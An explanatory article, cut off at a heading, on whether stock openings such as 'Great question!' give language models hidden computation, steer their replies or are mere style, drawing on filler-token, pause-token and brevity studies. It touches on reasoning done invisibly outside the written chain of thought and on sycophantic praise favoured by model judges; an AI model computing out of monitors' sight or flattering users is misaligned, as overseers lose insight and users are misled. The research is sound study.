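# Do Stock Preambles in AI Replies Do Hidden Computation, or Are They Only Style?

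## What a stock preamble is and what it could do

A stock preamble is a formulaic opening to a reply, such as "Great question!", "Certainly!" or "I'd be happy to help", that would fit almost any question and carries no information about the one asked. Such openings are familiar from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most users see them as a mannerism, and programmers who build on the models often want to remove them. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, suggests the instruction "Respond directly without preamble" and recommends stripping out any preamble that still appears.

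A language model computes its answer as it writes, one small piece of text at a time, so a stock preamble might help produce the answer that follows.

*Do Stop Me Now* (Kainan and Zychlinski, 2025) comes closest to a technical definition of a stock preamble. It calls replies boilerplate if they are interchangeable within their class, so one refusal can stand in for another, and one "You're welcome!" for another. A stock preamble is interchangeable in the same way, except that a real answer follows it.

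### One question, two replies

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) includes a word problem in which 834 students take music, they make up two-thirds of a school, and the model has to give the size of the school. A model could reply "1,251" or "Great question! I'd be happy to help. 1,251". Both replies tell the reader the same thing, but they differ for the model because the longer one puts about ten tokens between the question and the number. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, such as words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. "Great" and the exclamation mark are typically one token each.

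A model writes by repeating a single procedure. It takes all the text so far, meaning the question plus whatever part of the reply already exists, and passes it through a stack of layers. Out comes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the procedure again. One such run is a forward pass. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put it in one line:

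$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

Here $S_k$ is the text after $k$ steps, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, and $\oplus$ means "add to the end". In the short reply, the model has to start writing the number in the first forward pass after the question, while in the long reply it starts about ten passes later.

Whether those passes help depends on what a later token can get from an earlier one. At every layer, the network holds a vector called the hidden state for each token position. It computes two more vectors, a key and a value, from the hidden state $h$. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) defines both as linear projections, which means the network multiplies $h$ by one matrix, $W_K$, to get the key and by another, $W_V$, to get the value. Both matrices are fixed once training ends.

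A later position computes a third vector, a query, from its own hidden state. The network compares that query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights. This operation, called attention, is the only way one position receives information from another in a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current models.

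A token cannot attend to later tokens, so the keys and values of old positions never change, and the software can store them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. Raschka illustrates this in *coding the kv cache in llms* with the phrase "Time flies fast", where adding "fast" does not change the keys and values for "Time" and "flies". His two programs, one with a cache and one without, print identical text. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of KV caching, explains that at each step the new token's query attends to everything in the cache, and the step then adds one key/value entry per layer.

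Qwen3-235B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 94 layers, so a ten-token preamble adds 940 key/value entries between the question and the answer. The model can use all of them when it generates the answer. The vectors computed at the preamble's tokens can differ from question to question even when the words are the same, because each preamble position can attend to the question. The architecture therefore allows the network to do arithmetic about the 834 students at the position of the word "happy", but whether it does so is an empirical question.

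Levy and colleagues compare a language model to a person who must solve a problem on a whiteboard, but whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add only one word in each interval. Writing "Great question!" takes two intervals and adds nothing about the problem to the board. In a blog version of the paper, however, they add that the person rereads the board from the beginning before each interval, and that this rereading reconstructs the mental work that led to each word. Under that rule, work can happen even when the word written is empty, and the KV cache only saves the model from repeating that work. Levy and colleagues describe the added capacity as slight, and as the same for every token whatever its content.

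An empty phrase also cannot help with a question that comes after it, because the model processes the phrase's tokens without access to the question. A discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, infers this from how the models work, and *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) confirmed it in experiments. Meaningless tokens raised accuracy on the paper's tasks only when they came between the question and the answer, which is where a stock preamble comes.

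### The tools for testing it

To learn what empty words do, researchers have mostly studied filler tokens, which are simpler than a preamble like "Great question!". A filler token is a token with no bearing on the question, such as a dot or a counting number, placed before the answer. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, make the definition strict by using the same sequence for every question, so the tokens cannot carry information about any particular problem. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), an early paper on the subject, uses a looser definition that includes "Lorem ipsum" and repeating the question back to the user, which is close to an ordinary preamble. Developers can also train a model to use pause tokens, which are special tokens without content that give it extra room for computation before it answers.

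The main difficulty for any such test is chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out in words before its answer. Chain of thought puts real intermediate results into the text, where later passes can pick them up. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe it as the model's working memory. A model that may write "two-thirds is 834, so one-third is 417" has little need of ten empty tokens, and any benefit they gave would disappear in the much larger benefit of the written steps. (Filler can widen the work a model does before it answers but cannot lengthen the chain of dependent steps in the way that written results can.)

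Experimenters remove the written reasoning by using an immediate-answer setting, in which the model must give its answer at once. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, did this with a prompt ("No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number") and ten solved examples in the same format. The last word before the model began writing was "Answer:", which left it little to add except a number. In the filler condition, Greenblatt put a line of counting numbers after the problem and told the model that this was extra space for processing it. Uplift is the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over the same test without the added tokens. If a model goes from 45% to 51%, the uplift is six points.

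If a model reasons by default, the experimenter also has to switch its reasoning off. Brauer and colleagues did this for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model by supplying an empty reasoning section, so the model continued as if it had already finished reasoning.

That trick is a case of prefilling, which means supplying the first tokens of a model's reply and letting the model continue from them. An older page of Anthropic's documentation, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, gives an example in which the user asks for Claude's favourite colour, the programmer supplies an opening that ends "it would be green because", and Claude has to finish the sentence. The same page recommends prefilling a single curly bracket to make the model skip its preamble and output structured data directly. Engineers also use "prefill" in a different sense, for the phase in which a model processes its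 whole input before it writes anything.

Prefilling is useful because it separates two questions that ordinary use runs together. Wang and colleagues split the probability of a reply into the probability of its opening $c$ and the probability of the continuation $y$ given that opening, where $x$ is the prompt:

$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

Suppose someone collected a million chats and found that replies beginning "Great question!" were more often wrong. The phrase might make answers worse, but it is equally possible that models write it more often in answer to confused questions, which is a fact about $p(c \mid x)$. Prefilling every reply with the same opening isolates $p(y \mid x, c)$, the quantity of interest. This has become harder on some commercial models, since Anthropic dropped support for prefilling starting with its Claude 4.6 generation, but researchers can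 still prefill models whose weights they can run themselves.

### Three views and what each predicts

There are three main accounts of what a stock preamble does.

- **Style:** the preamble is a habit of tone left over from training, and the answer would be just as good without it.
- **Computation:** the preamble's tokens give the model extra positions at which to work on the question before it commits to an answer.
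- **Steering:** the preamble's words make a certain kind of continuation more likely, so the choice of opening changes what follows.

Each account leads to a different expectation about what happens to accuracy when an experimenter tampers with the preamble.

| Change to the preamble | If it is only style | If it adds computation | If it steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Delete it | No change | Loss | Loss |
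| (b) Replace it with dots of equal length | No change | No change | Loss |
| (c) Replace it with a different opening phrase | No change | No change | Change, up or down |

Deleting the preamble is the obvious experiment, but it is the least informative of the three. If accuracy dropped, the preamble would be more than style, but it could be helping either by giving the model room for hidden computation or by steering the rest of the reply with its words. Replacing the preamble with dots separates these explanations because it removes the words but keeps the token positions. If deletion lowers accuracy and replacement with dots does not, the extra positions were what helped.

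"Delete" must mean that the model wrote its answer without the phrase in its context. Stripping the preamble afterwards, as Anthropic suggests for stray cases, changes only what the user sees, because the answer has already been written. Telling the model not to write a preamble does remove the tokens, but it also changes the prompt, and the new instruction could itself affect the answer.

The table's predictions rest on simplifying assumptions. The losses in the steering column depend on the original phrase being a helpful cue. If "Great question!" nudges a model towards agreeing with a mistaken user, deleting it should raise accuracy. The predictions in the computation column depend on the new phrase in (c) being as long as the old one, and on the dots in (b) supporting computation as well as words do. The assumption about dots is doubtful. Brauer and colleagues got similar gains from dots,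 counting numbers and the alphabet, but smaller ones from scrambled sequences, and Baherwani and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the filler and the model. A loss in (b) is still evidence for steering, though a poor choice of filler could cause some of it. Accuracy is also a narrow measure because it requires questions with a checkable answer, whereas many preambles introduce advice or an essay.

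The views are compatible. A phrase can both give the model room to compute and steer its reply, and on some questions it may do neither. If both effects are present and simply add up, the loss in (b) measures the steering, and any further loss in (a) measures the computation. Even filler chosen to be meaningless can steer the model. Baherwani and colleagues warn that their tokens may act as procedural cues, and they don't credit the uplift to extra computation alone, partly because inserting tokens also shifts positions and attention patterns. With one model, Qwen3.5-397B, unrelated lists of animals or fruits cut multiplication accuracy to nearly zero. The lists also led the model to drop its short answer format and write at length, which coincided with the fall in accuracy.

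No known study makes all three changes to ordinary preambles. The evidence comes from related experiments, mainly ones that use filler instead of making change (b) and fixed openings instead of making change (c). Applying any of these results to "Great question!" requires an inference.

### Before or after the reasoning

Unlike in the cases discussed so far, many current systems reason before they write the preamble. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought first and then the reply, which is usually where the pleasantries appear. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, shows that Claude's thinking arrives in separate blocks before the response text. By the time such a model writes "Great question!", it may already have worked out the 1,251 students. In that case, ten more positions can contribute little to the number, and changing the opening is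 unlikely to alter it.

If deleting a reasoning model's preambles doesn't change its accuracy, that is only weak evidence that preambles are only style. All three views allow for this result, because the answer was already in the text before the preamble began. The preamble could still steer whatever the reasoning left open, such as the tone of the reply or how firmly it contradicts the user.

When Claude uses outside tools, it can also think between tool calls, so a line written before the first call may precede part of the reasoning. Kainan and Zychlinski note that reasoning models also tend to begin their thinking with stock phrases like "So, the user asked...". Such a phrase comes before the rest of the reasoning and the answer, so it can influence far more than a courtesy at the top of the finished reply.

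According to Anthropic's prompting guide, most current Claude models answer easier queries directly, without reasoning first. The exceptions are Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which at high effort settings think before almost every reply. For the other models, a preamble is most likely to be the only text between question and answer when the question is easy, which is also when extra computation would help least.

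## The view that preambles are only style

The style view has simplicity on its side: it needs no hidden work at empty tokens, only facts about how developers train chatbots.

### Where stock openings come from

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of existing text. In post-training, it learns to act as an assistant, first from example replies and then from judgements of its own replies. People say "good question" to each other, so the phrase is in the pretraining text, but the model's habit of using it seems to come from post-training. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wording of several models and found that, without post-training, their most frequent first words overlap heavily, such as "the", "and" and "of". After post-training, each model had its own phrases, such as "let me" and "know if" for Google's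 Gemma.

Some developers wrote preambles into the training data by hand. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, turned a pretrained model into an assistant with only 1,000 example replies. They wrote 200 of the replies themselves, and many of those acknowledge the question before answering it. Their general hypothesis, that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining and post-training only teaches it which format to use, fits the style view. But they also reported that the acknowledgements generally improved the model's performance in preliminary experiments, and guessed that they help the model form a chain of thought. They gave no figures, and an acknowledgement can restate the question, which "Great question!" does not. Still, it is awkward for the style view that the people who put such openings into an early assistant thought the openings did more than set a tone.

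Most assistants also go through preference training. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which one they would choose, and the developer trains the assistant to write replies that score well. If $W(Q, R)$ is the score of reply $R$ to question $Q$, the usual formula for the probability that one reply beats another is

$$P(R_1 \succ R_2 \mid Q) = \sigma\big(W(Q, R_1) - W(Q, R_2)\big)$$

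where $\sigma$ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a compliment at the top adds 0.4 to the score of an otherwise identical reply. The reply with the compliment then wins about 60% of the time, at the cost of a few tokens. If that holds across most questions, training for a higher score will make the compliment a habit, whether or not it does the answer any good.

The evidence that the scores favour such text is mixed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used 100 questions that voice an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o wrote two replies to each, differing mainly in how much they flattered the user. (Their sample of a flattering reply begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!") Three commercial language models, acting as judges, picked the flattering version about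 75–85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time. The study's four reward models picked it at about the human rate or less often. However, they picked wordier replies in 60.1% of cases, and adding a preamble makes a reply wordier.

So the evidence for this account of where preambles come from is strongest when a developer uses a language model as the judge. The rewriting also changed the whole reply, not just its first line, so these percentages don't isolate the effect of an opening compliment.

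The places where praise turns up fit a social habit too. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measured how often models praise users more than they deserve, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the rate was 41.9% on moral reasoning, against 1.3% on economics questions and 0.3% on chemistry. If models used praise as room to think, one would expect more of it on chemistry problems than that. (The measure counts praise anywhere in a reply, most of it aimed at the user's answer or conclusion, and a bare "Certainly!" would not register.)

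None of this shows whether a stock preamble affects the answer that follows, since a phrase that training rewarded for its tone could still have that side effect.

### How predictable the words are

A better argument for the style view is that the important decision often seems to come before the first word. Kainan and Zychlinski showed this for whole boilerplate replies. They assembled about 3,000 chats in four classes: requests that a model should refuse, chats that end with the user's thanks, greetings, and ordinary conversation. For each chat, they ran a single forward pass of a model and recorded the vector of log probabilities for the first token of the reply.

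To classify a new chat, their program finds the three chats with the most similar vectors and takes the majority label. They split the data into five parts and tested on each part in turn, using the other four as the reference set. Accuracy was 99.4–99.7% for three small open models and 99.8% for two reasoning models, whose thinking section the experimenters left empty. It was 97.4% for GPT-4o and 97.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though those services return only the 20 most likely tokens.

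The vector appears to track the coming reply, though these figures alone don't show it. The labels come from how Kainan and Zychlinski built the chats, not from what the models went on to write, so the program might only be recognising kinds of request. Two of their observations count against that. When they asked for a Black Forest cake recipe and added a system prompt that forbade giving one, the vector moved towards the refusals, though the user's request was the same. Some chats in the "ordinary" class also landed near the refusals because they lacked something the model needed. For example, a model has to turn down a request to translate "the sentence below" when there is no sentence below it.

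If that is right, "I'm sorry" expresses a refusal already settled while the network was reading the prompt, and "Certainly!" might express a decision to help in the same way. But the result doesn't extend to preambles such as "Great question! I'd be happy to help." The four-way classification would count the answer "1,251" as ordinary conversation with or without that preamble, and it doesn't show whether the network has worked out the size of the school by the time it writes "Great".

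Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, worked at the level of single tokens. They took a small sample of training data for agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), shuffled it so that each answer sat under the wrong question, and trained a copy of the model on the result. The copy could learn only the parts of an answer that do not depend on the question. They then compared the two models on each token $y_k$ of the properly matched data:

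$$LD(y_k) = l_s(y_k) - l_o(y_k)$$

$l_s$ is the prediction loss of the copy trained on shuffled data, and $l_o$ is that of the original model. A lower loss means a better prediction. If $l_s - l_o$ is zero or negative, the method classifies the token as boilerplate. It classifies phrases such as "Based on the user's request" as boilerplate, but not the name of the tool that the task requires. It would almost certainly classify "Great question!" as boilerplate too.

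Ye and colleagues used the split to give the other tokens more weight in training. This raised average scores on four agent benchmarks from 52.5 to 59.3 for one model and from 55.4 to 60.0 for another, which is a good reason not to spend training effort on stock phrases. But the result doesn't show what happens when the phrases are removed, because the retrained models could still write them during the benchmarks.

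The more serious problem with the argument from predictability is that it concerns only the words, not the hidden states behind them. The word "happy" in "I'd be happy to help" is equally easy to predict whether or not the network does any arithmetic at that position.

### What happens when replies get shorter

If stock phrases are only style, models should do as well without them. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) labelled the parts of 500 replies that ten models, now rather old, gave to factual questions. The bare answer made up about 42% of the text, and conversational padding, including closing lines such as "I hope that helps!", made up about 5.2%. About 19% of replies did not start with the answer, mostly because pleasantries came first. In the rest, the model answered straight away, with no preamble to help it.

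Asking for the minimal answer shortened replies by up to 88% and raised their scores on ROUGE-L, which measures quality by overlap with a reference answer. Most of the reference answers were short, so cutting surplus words raises the score even if the answer is no more accurate. Tests that check whether answers are correct are more useful for this question.

The broadest of these is *CAVEWOMAN*, by Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), named after a popular prompt that makes models talk like cavemen to save tokens. They ran eight models on 11,465 questions from five datasets, at five levels of compression. In one half they compressed the question and let the model answer freely, and in the other they left the question unchanged and told the model to compress its reply.

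In the uncompressed baseline, the model was asked to reason step by step in full sentences. At the "telegraphic" level, it had to drop articles, prepositions and conjunctions but still show each step. The next level allowed only nouns and main verbs, and the one after that only nouns, though both also allowed numbers and symbols. At the strictest level, the whole reply had to fit in 15 tokens, which leaves room for little except the answer. The tests included GSM8K (school maths problems), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and ARC-Easy (simple multiple-choice science questions). Accuracy for five of the models, in percent, was as follows:

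| Model | GSM8K, full sentences | GSM8K, telegraphic | GSM8K, 15 tokens | BoolQ, full sentences | BoolQ, 15 tokens | ARC-Easy, full sentences | ARC-Easy, 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 95.6 | 57.5 | 87.6 | 90.8 | 97.9 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.9 | 96.3 | 69.2 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 99.1 | 98.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.1 | 95.9 | 12.7 | 85.7 | 87.5 | 96.9 | 95.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 38.5 | 89.7 | 90.9 | 98.7 | 99.2 |
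| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.4 | 72.3 | 23.8 | 79.4 | 85.0 | 95.4 | 94.8 |

The telegraphic column is the most relevant to preambles because the telegraphic rule removes words like "the" and "of", which are about as close to filler as ordinary prose gets, but keeps the steps of the working. If models used these nearly empty positions for important computation, removing them should lower accuracy. For the four commercial models, accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +4.1 points, which agrees with tests from 2023 in which filler gave models no benefit. The small Qwen model lost ten points, perhaps because it had fewer positions for computation, but just as plausibly because it had trouble writing in an unfamiliar style.

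By contrast, applying the same telegraphic filter to the GSM8K problems themselves lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 89.8% to 74.4%. Small words in a question can carry information that the model can't get elsewhere.

At 15 tokens the maths scores collapse, while the scores on the passages and the science questions barely change. Written steps matter for arithmetic, then, but on the easier questions the models needed neither explanation nor courtesy to get the answer right. (GPT-5.4 is a partial exception to all of this, since it also reasons in hidden tokens that the instruction did not shorten.)

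Adeyemi and colleagues also found that automated scoring can distort comparisons between long and short replies. Their software extracts the final answer from each reply and marks the reply wrong if it can't find one. On a set of science and maths questions, Gemma-4-E4B seemed to gain 35.3 points from telegraphic replies. But the software found an answer in only 49% of its full-sentence replies, against 88% of the telegraphic ones, so Adeyemi and colleagues do not treat the gain as better reasoning.

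### When shorter looks better

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports a much larger effect. When the prompt asked for brief replies, the median reply of large models fell from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. On the face of it, much of what large models write makes their answers less accurate.

However, the gain was measured only on problems where large models had done badly. Hakim first ran 31 models on 1,485 problems and picked out the 115 on which small models beat large ones. The brevity experiment ran seven of the models on only those 115. Scores on problems that a model tends to fail have much more room to rise than to fall, so almost any change of prompt would have a good chance of looking helpful. The small models, which the selection favoured, lost 3.1 points under the same instruction. Hakim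 also chose the large models partly because they tend to over-elaborate, and calls the headline result, a two-thirds cut in the gap between large and small models, an upper bound. The reversal in the paper's title, where large models overtake small ones, happened on two datasets that contributed 13 and 11 problems.

The brief prompts also changed the format of the answer. The ordinary multiple-choice prompt gave the question and the word "Answer:", while the brief one asked for "just the letter" and one sentence of explanation. As in the study by Adeyemi and colleagues, a reply counted as wrong if the software found no answer in it. Hakim checked 200 random replies by hand and found that the software had read 98.5% of them correctly. But misreadings would be more common in the 115 problems, because a misread reply looks like a failure and Hakim was selecting for failures.

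The results still support the more modest conclusion that a little explanation was better than none, even on problems chosen in a way that makes long replies look bad. The large models scored 61.7% when prompted for the answer alone, about five points lower than with the brief prompts.

Neither study looked at work that takes many steps and tools, but Cavaglione (2026) did in *I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks*. Cavaglione ran Claude Haiku 4.5 as a coding agent on 101 real software problems, once normally and once with the caveman prompt added to its instructions. Of the 92 problems with usable results, the agent solved 86 normally and 83 with the prompt, a difference that is not statistically significant. Output fell by only 14%, because prose made up 13.3% of the agent's normal output and the rest was code and commands.

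This test bears more directly on preambles than the others. On one task the normal agent began "I'll start by understanding the codebase structure", a line that would fit almost any programming job. It wrote 20 such blocks of prose, while the caveman version wrote two. Cutting this prose did no clear harm, but the two versions produced identical code on only three of the 79 problems that both solved. On 34% of all problems, the caveman version used more tokens than the normal agent. In the most extreme case, it fixed the bug and then kept searching the rest of the code, making 69 tool calls compared with the normal agent's 24.

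Cavaglione concludes that a change of style in the prompt "rewires the trajectory", which would count against the view that preambles are only style. The comparison doesn't quite support that conclusion, because Cavaglione ran each version only once per problem. A second run of the normal agent might also have produced different code.

### A brevity instruction removes more than the preamble

The obvious objection to all these experiments is that none of them deletes a preamble and leaves everything else alone. A model that obeys "be brief" drops its explanations along with its pleasantries, and the instruction is itself new text that can change how the model works. If the effects simply add up, the measured change in accuracy has three parts:

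$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{preamble}} + \Delta_{\text{explanation}} + \Delta_{\text{instruction}}$$

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.3 points on GSM8K when it wrote telegraphically. If cutting explanation never raises accuracy and the instruction itself has no effect, then dropping any preamble cannot have lowered its score. But instructions can affect accuracy. GPT-4o gained 4.1 points with the same prompt, so the prompt may have helped it, and a benefit of that size for Sonnet could offset a loss of a few points from dropping the preamble.

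The baseline replies may also have contained few preambles, in which case the experiments could not measure the effect of removing them. Adeyemi and colleagues asked for reasoning straight away in their baseline prompt, and the full-sentence reply they print as an example begins "To determine if this attraction is a roller coaster ride", with no courtesy before it. Hakim used bare question-and-answer prompts for the baseline, which do not invite small talk either.

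The studies put an upper limit on a preamble's effect but don't measure it, and the limit depends on the kind of question. On BoolQ and ARC-Easy, the four commercial models lost at most 1.7 points when they dropped nearly all their words, so a preamble could have contributed little unless the new prompt hid the loss. On GSM8K the limit is too loose to be of much use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 58.6 points when limited to 15 tokens. The missing arithmetic steps surely account for most of that, but the figures would look much the same if ten empty tokens before the number added two or three points.

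## The view that extra tokens give extra computation

If empty tokens do raise arithmetic scores by a few points, the network must be doing something useful while processing them. There is a clear theoretical limit on what it could do there, and several groups have trained models specifically to use such tokens.

### Extra columns but no extra steps

It helps to picture the hidden states as a grid, with one column for each token and one row for each layer. Let $h_i^{(k)}$ be the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $k$, where $h_i^{(0)}$ represents only the token and its position. Each layer works from the row below it:

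$$h_i^{(k)} = F_k\big(h_1^{(k-1)}, h_2^{(k-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(k-1)}\big)$$

The number of sequential steps needed to produce a hidden state depends on its row, not its column. A state in row 1 needs one step, because it depends only on the tokens. A state in row 2 depends on row 1, so it needs two, and a state in row $k$ needs $k$. In a model with $L$ layers, at most $L$ sequential steps lie between the question and the first token of the answer. Inserting $n$ filler tokens between them adds $n$ columns of computation to the grid, but the longest chain is still $L$ steps.

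When a model writes a preamble, the tenth pass can't continue a calculation from where the ninth stopped, even though it starts only after the ninth has finished. The top row of the ninth column affects only the choice of the next token. The tenth column starts again at the bottom, and when it computes layer $k$ it can read the ninth column only up to row $k-1$.

Written reasoning gets around this because the token itself carries a result. If a model writes "417" for a third of the school in the earlier example, that number can depend on all $L$ layers of work, and the next column receives it at the bottom with $L$ fresh layers to use. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, estimate that $M$ written tokens allow roughly $M \cdot L$ steps in sequence, while $M$ empty ones leave the number at $L$. A phrase that is the same for every question carries no result, since "happy"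 enters the next column as the same vector whether the school has 1,251 students or 900. (When a model chooses between several openings, the choice can carry information, which is a matter for the steering view.)

The blog post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* describes filler as letting a model enlarge its layers, and chain of thought as letting it add layers.

### A wide problem and a deep one

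One small case of a problem called 3SUM is deciding whether any three of the numbers 3, 8, 4, 6, 1 and 2 add up to a multiple of ten. There are 20 ways to pick three numbers, and only 3 + 6 + 1 works. No check depends on the result of another, so twenty people could each do one at the same time.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot*, by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, describes how a network can do it with one filler token for each of the 15 pairs. The tokens are identical, so only a token's position can determine which pair it handles. In one layer, the token for the pair (3, 6) attends to both numbers and adds them to get 9. In the next layer, it searches the list for a 1 and finds it. In a third, the last position before the answer attends to all 15 tokens and checks whether any of them found a match. A list of 60 numbers would need 1,770 filler tokens but still three layers.

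In another example, the ten digits 7, 4, 6, 8, 5, 2, 3, 9, 4, 1 are in slots numbered 0 to 9, and the total starts at 3. Each step adds the digit in the slot whose number matches the last digit of the total. Slot 3 holds 8, so the total becomes 11. Slot 1 holds 4, which makes 15, slot 5 holds 2, which makes 17, and after ten sums the total is 50. Each sum depends on the one before it, because the previous total determines which digit to add. A network that does one sum per layer and has only six layers can't reach the tenth sum this way, even with a thousand filler tokens. But even a very shallow network can finish if it can write down each total.

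The limit is less strict in practice than it sounds. Large models have dozens of layers, and width can sometimes stand in for depth. A total's last digit has only ten possible values, so ten filler tokens could each take one value and work out where two steps from it would lead. The next two rounds could combine those results to cover four steps and then eight, and a fourth round could add the remaining two, completing the chain in four rounds instead of ten. But this method needs a filler token for every possible intermediate result, so it becomes impractical when there are thousands of them.

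One commenter on the blog post argues that if filler lets a model finish one difficult step in fewer layers, more layers remain for the other steps, so filler can raise scores even on problems that look serial. Another commenter reports an informal test on questions like "when was Obama's wife born?", which take two lookups in a row. Models did about equally badly with or without dots, and much better when they wrote down the wife's name first.

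### Theorems about blank tokens

Computer scientists have made the limit precise by comparing transformers to circuits of logic gates. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth (number of layers), however long the input, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates can include threshold gates, which check whether more than a set number of their inputs are on.

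Earlier work had shown that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Pfau and colleagues point out that the same proof covers transformers with filler, as long as the number of filler tokens is at most a power of the input length, so filler can't help with problems outside that class. Most theorists think these include graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path links two points in a network. Transformers can solve such problems with a long enough chain of thought.

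Filler tokens probably help with problems within $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Pfau and colleagues explain this in terms of quantifier depth, the number of nested "there is" or "for every" clauses needed to state a problem. 3SUM needs three "there is" clauses, one for each of the numbers that must sum to zero. Each clause multiplies the number of cases by the length $n$ of the list. Attention compares positions in pairs, which is enough for two clauses, but a third can require more comparisons than the network has room for. With $n^k$ filler tokens, each way of choosing $k$ items can have its own token.

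In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that transformers with enough blank tokens, again up to some power of $n$, can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. The proof assumes a slightly idealised form of attention. To solve problems outside this class, they had to let the network repeat a block of its layers more times for longer inputs, which adds the depth that blank tokens lack. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found that such results hold for several kinds of attention and widths of network, and that depth and the precision of the network's arithmetic matter most.

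None of this proves that a transformer without blanks is weaker. London and Kanade (2025) proved it in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* for networks that store each number with a fixed number of bits. The question is still open if the number of bits can grow slowly with the length of the input, because of a long-standing gap in what theorists know about $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

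Under the general construction, a question of 100 tokens with three nested clauses would need $100^3$, or a million, blank tokens. A stock preamble such as "Great question! I'd be happy to help." supplies about ten, however long the question is. London and Kanade write that a task may need far more pause tokens than input tokens. The theorems don't rule out a benefit from ten, since a large model can handle many cases at a single position, but they give no particular reason to expect one. They also describe what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, which training may never find.

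### Training small models to use dots

To test what a transformer learns in training, Pfau and colleagues trained one with four layers and 34 million parameters from scratch on ten million puzzles. In their version of 3SUM, each item in the list was a group of digits, usually three, and the puzzle was whether the list had three items whose digits added up to a multiple of ten in every position. In one format, the sums of all the pairs came between the list and the answer. In another, dots replaced those sums, and in the third, the answer came right after the list.

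Their second task was to count the pairs in a list that sum to zero, with every digit disguised by a random shift. The last token of the question identified the shift, so the model couldn't start counting while reading the list. The filler repeated part of the list between the dots, much as a chatbot might repeat the question. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the figures for the second task are the best of five runs.

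| Task | Written steps | Filler | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM, 12 items | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Disguised pairs | 95.1 | 93.6 | 78.7 |

The 66% accuracy of the models without filler is close to guessing, even though they got five times as many passes through the training data. On lists of only six items, the model learned 3SUM with or without dots, which suggests that it failed on the longer lists without dots because it had too little computation.

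Pfau and colleagues tested whether a trained model did useful computation at the dots by freezing it and retraining only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. The retrained layer might have been doing the work itself, so they repeated the test on an easier version of 3SUM that needs no filler, where 2% of the dots were enough for a perfect score. On the harder version, then, the extra dots probably supplied results that the last layer couldn't compute alone.

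However, the model needed a lot of help to learn to use the dots. Its training data mixed puzzles with dots and puzzles with written pair sums, which amount to a worked demonstration of the parallel method. When it trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71% from all three random starts, no better than without filler. Pfau and colleagues also tried written steps that resemble human reasoning, where each step depends on the result of the last. In eight of nine runs, training on these steps did not help the model use dots.

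Ordinary text contains many more demonstrations of that serial kind, so they concluded in 2024 that language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. Brauer and colleagues have since measured gains from filler in ordinary open-weights models, so the special training isn't always necessary.

The filler was also longer than a stock preamble. Pfau and colleagues gave the model roughly $n^2$ dots for a list of $n$ items, or well over a hundred dots for twelve items. With lists of eight, filler helped only when each item had at least six digits. They therefore did not expect plain addition to be complex enough for filler to help a large model.

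London and Kanade found a similar pattern when they trained a two-layer transformer to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Without pause tokens, its accuracy had fallen to chance by the time strings reached 100 bits. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 200 bits when every position could attend to the whole string, and was better still with pause tokens and the usual one-way attention. Pause tokens come after the string and can attend to all of it, an advantage that preamble tokens share. But this model also needed help, because no version beat chance when the final answer was the only feedback. London and Kanade had to supply the correct intermediate results for the model to produce at its pause tokens.

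### Pause tokens in language models

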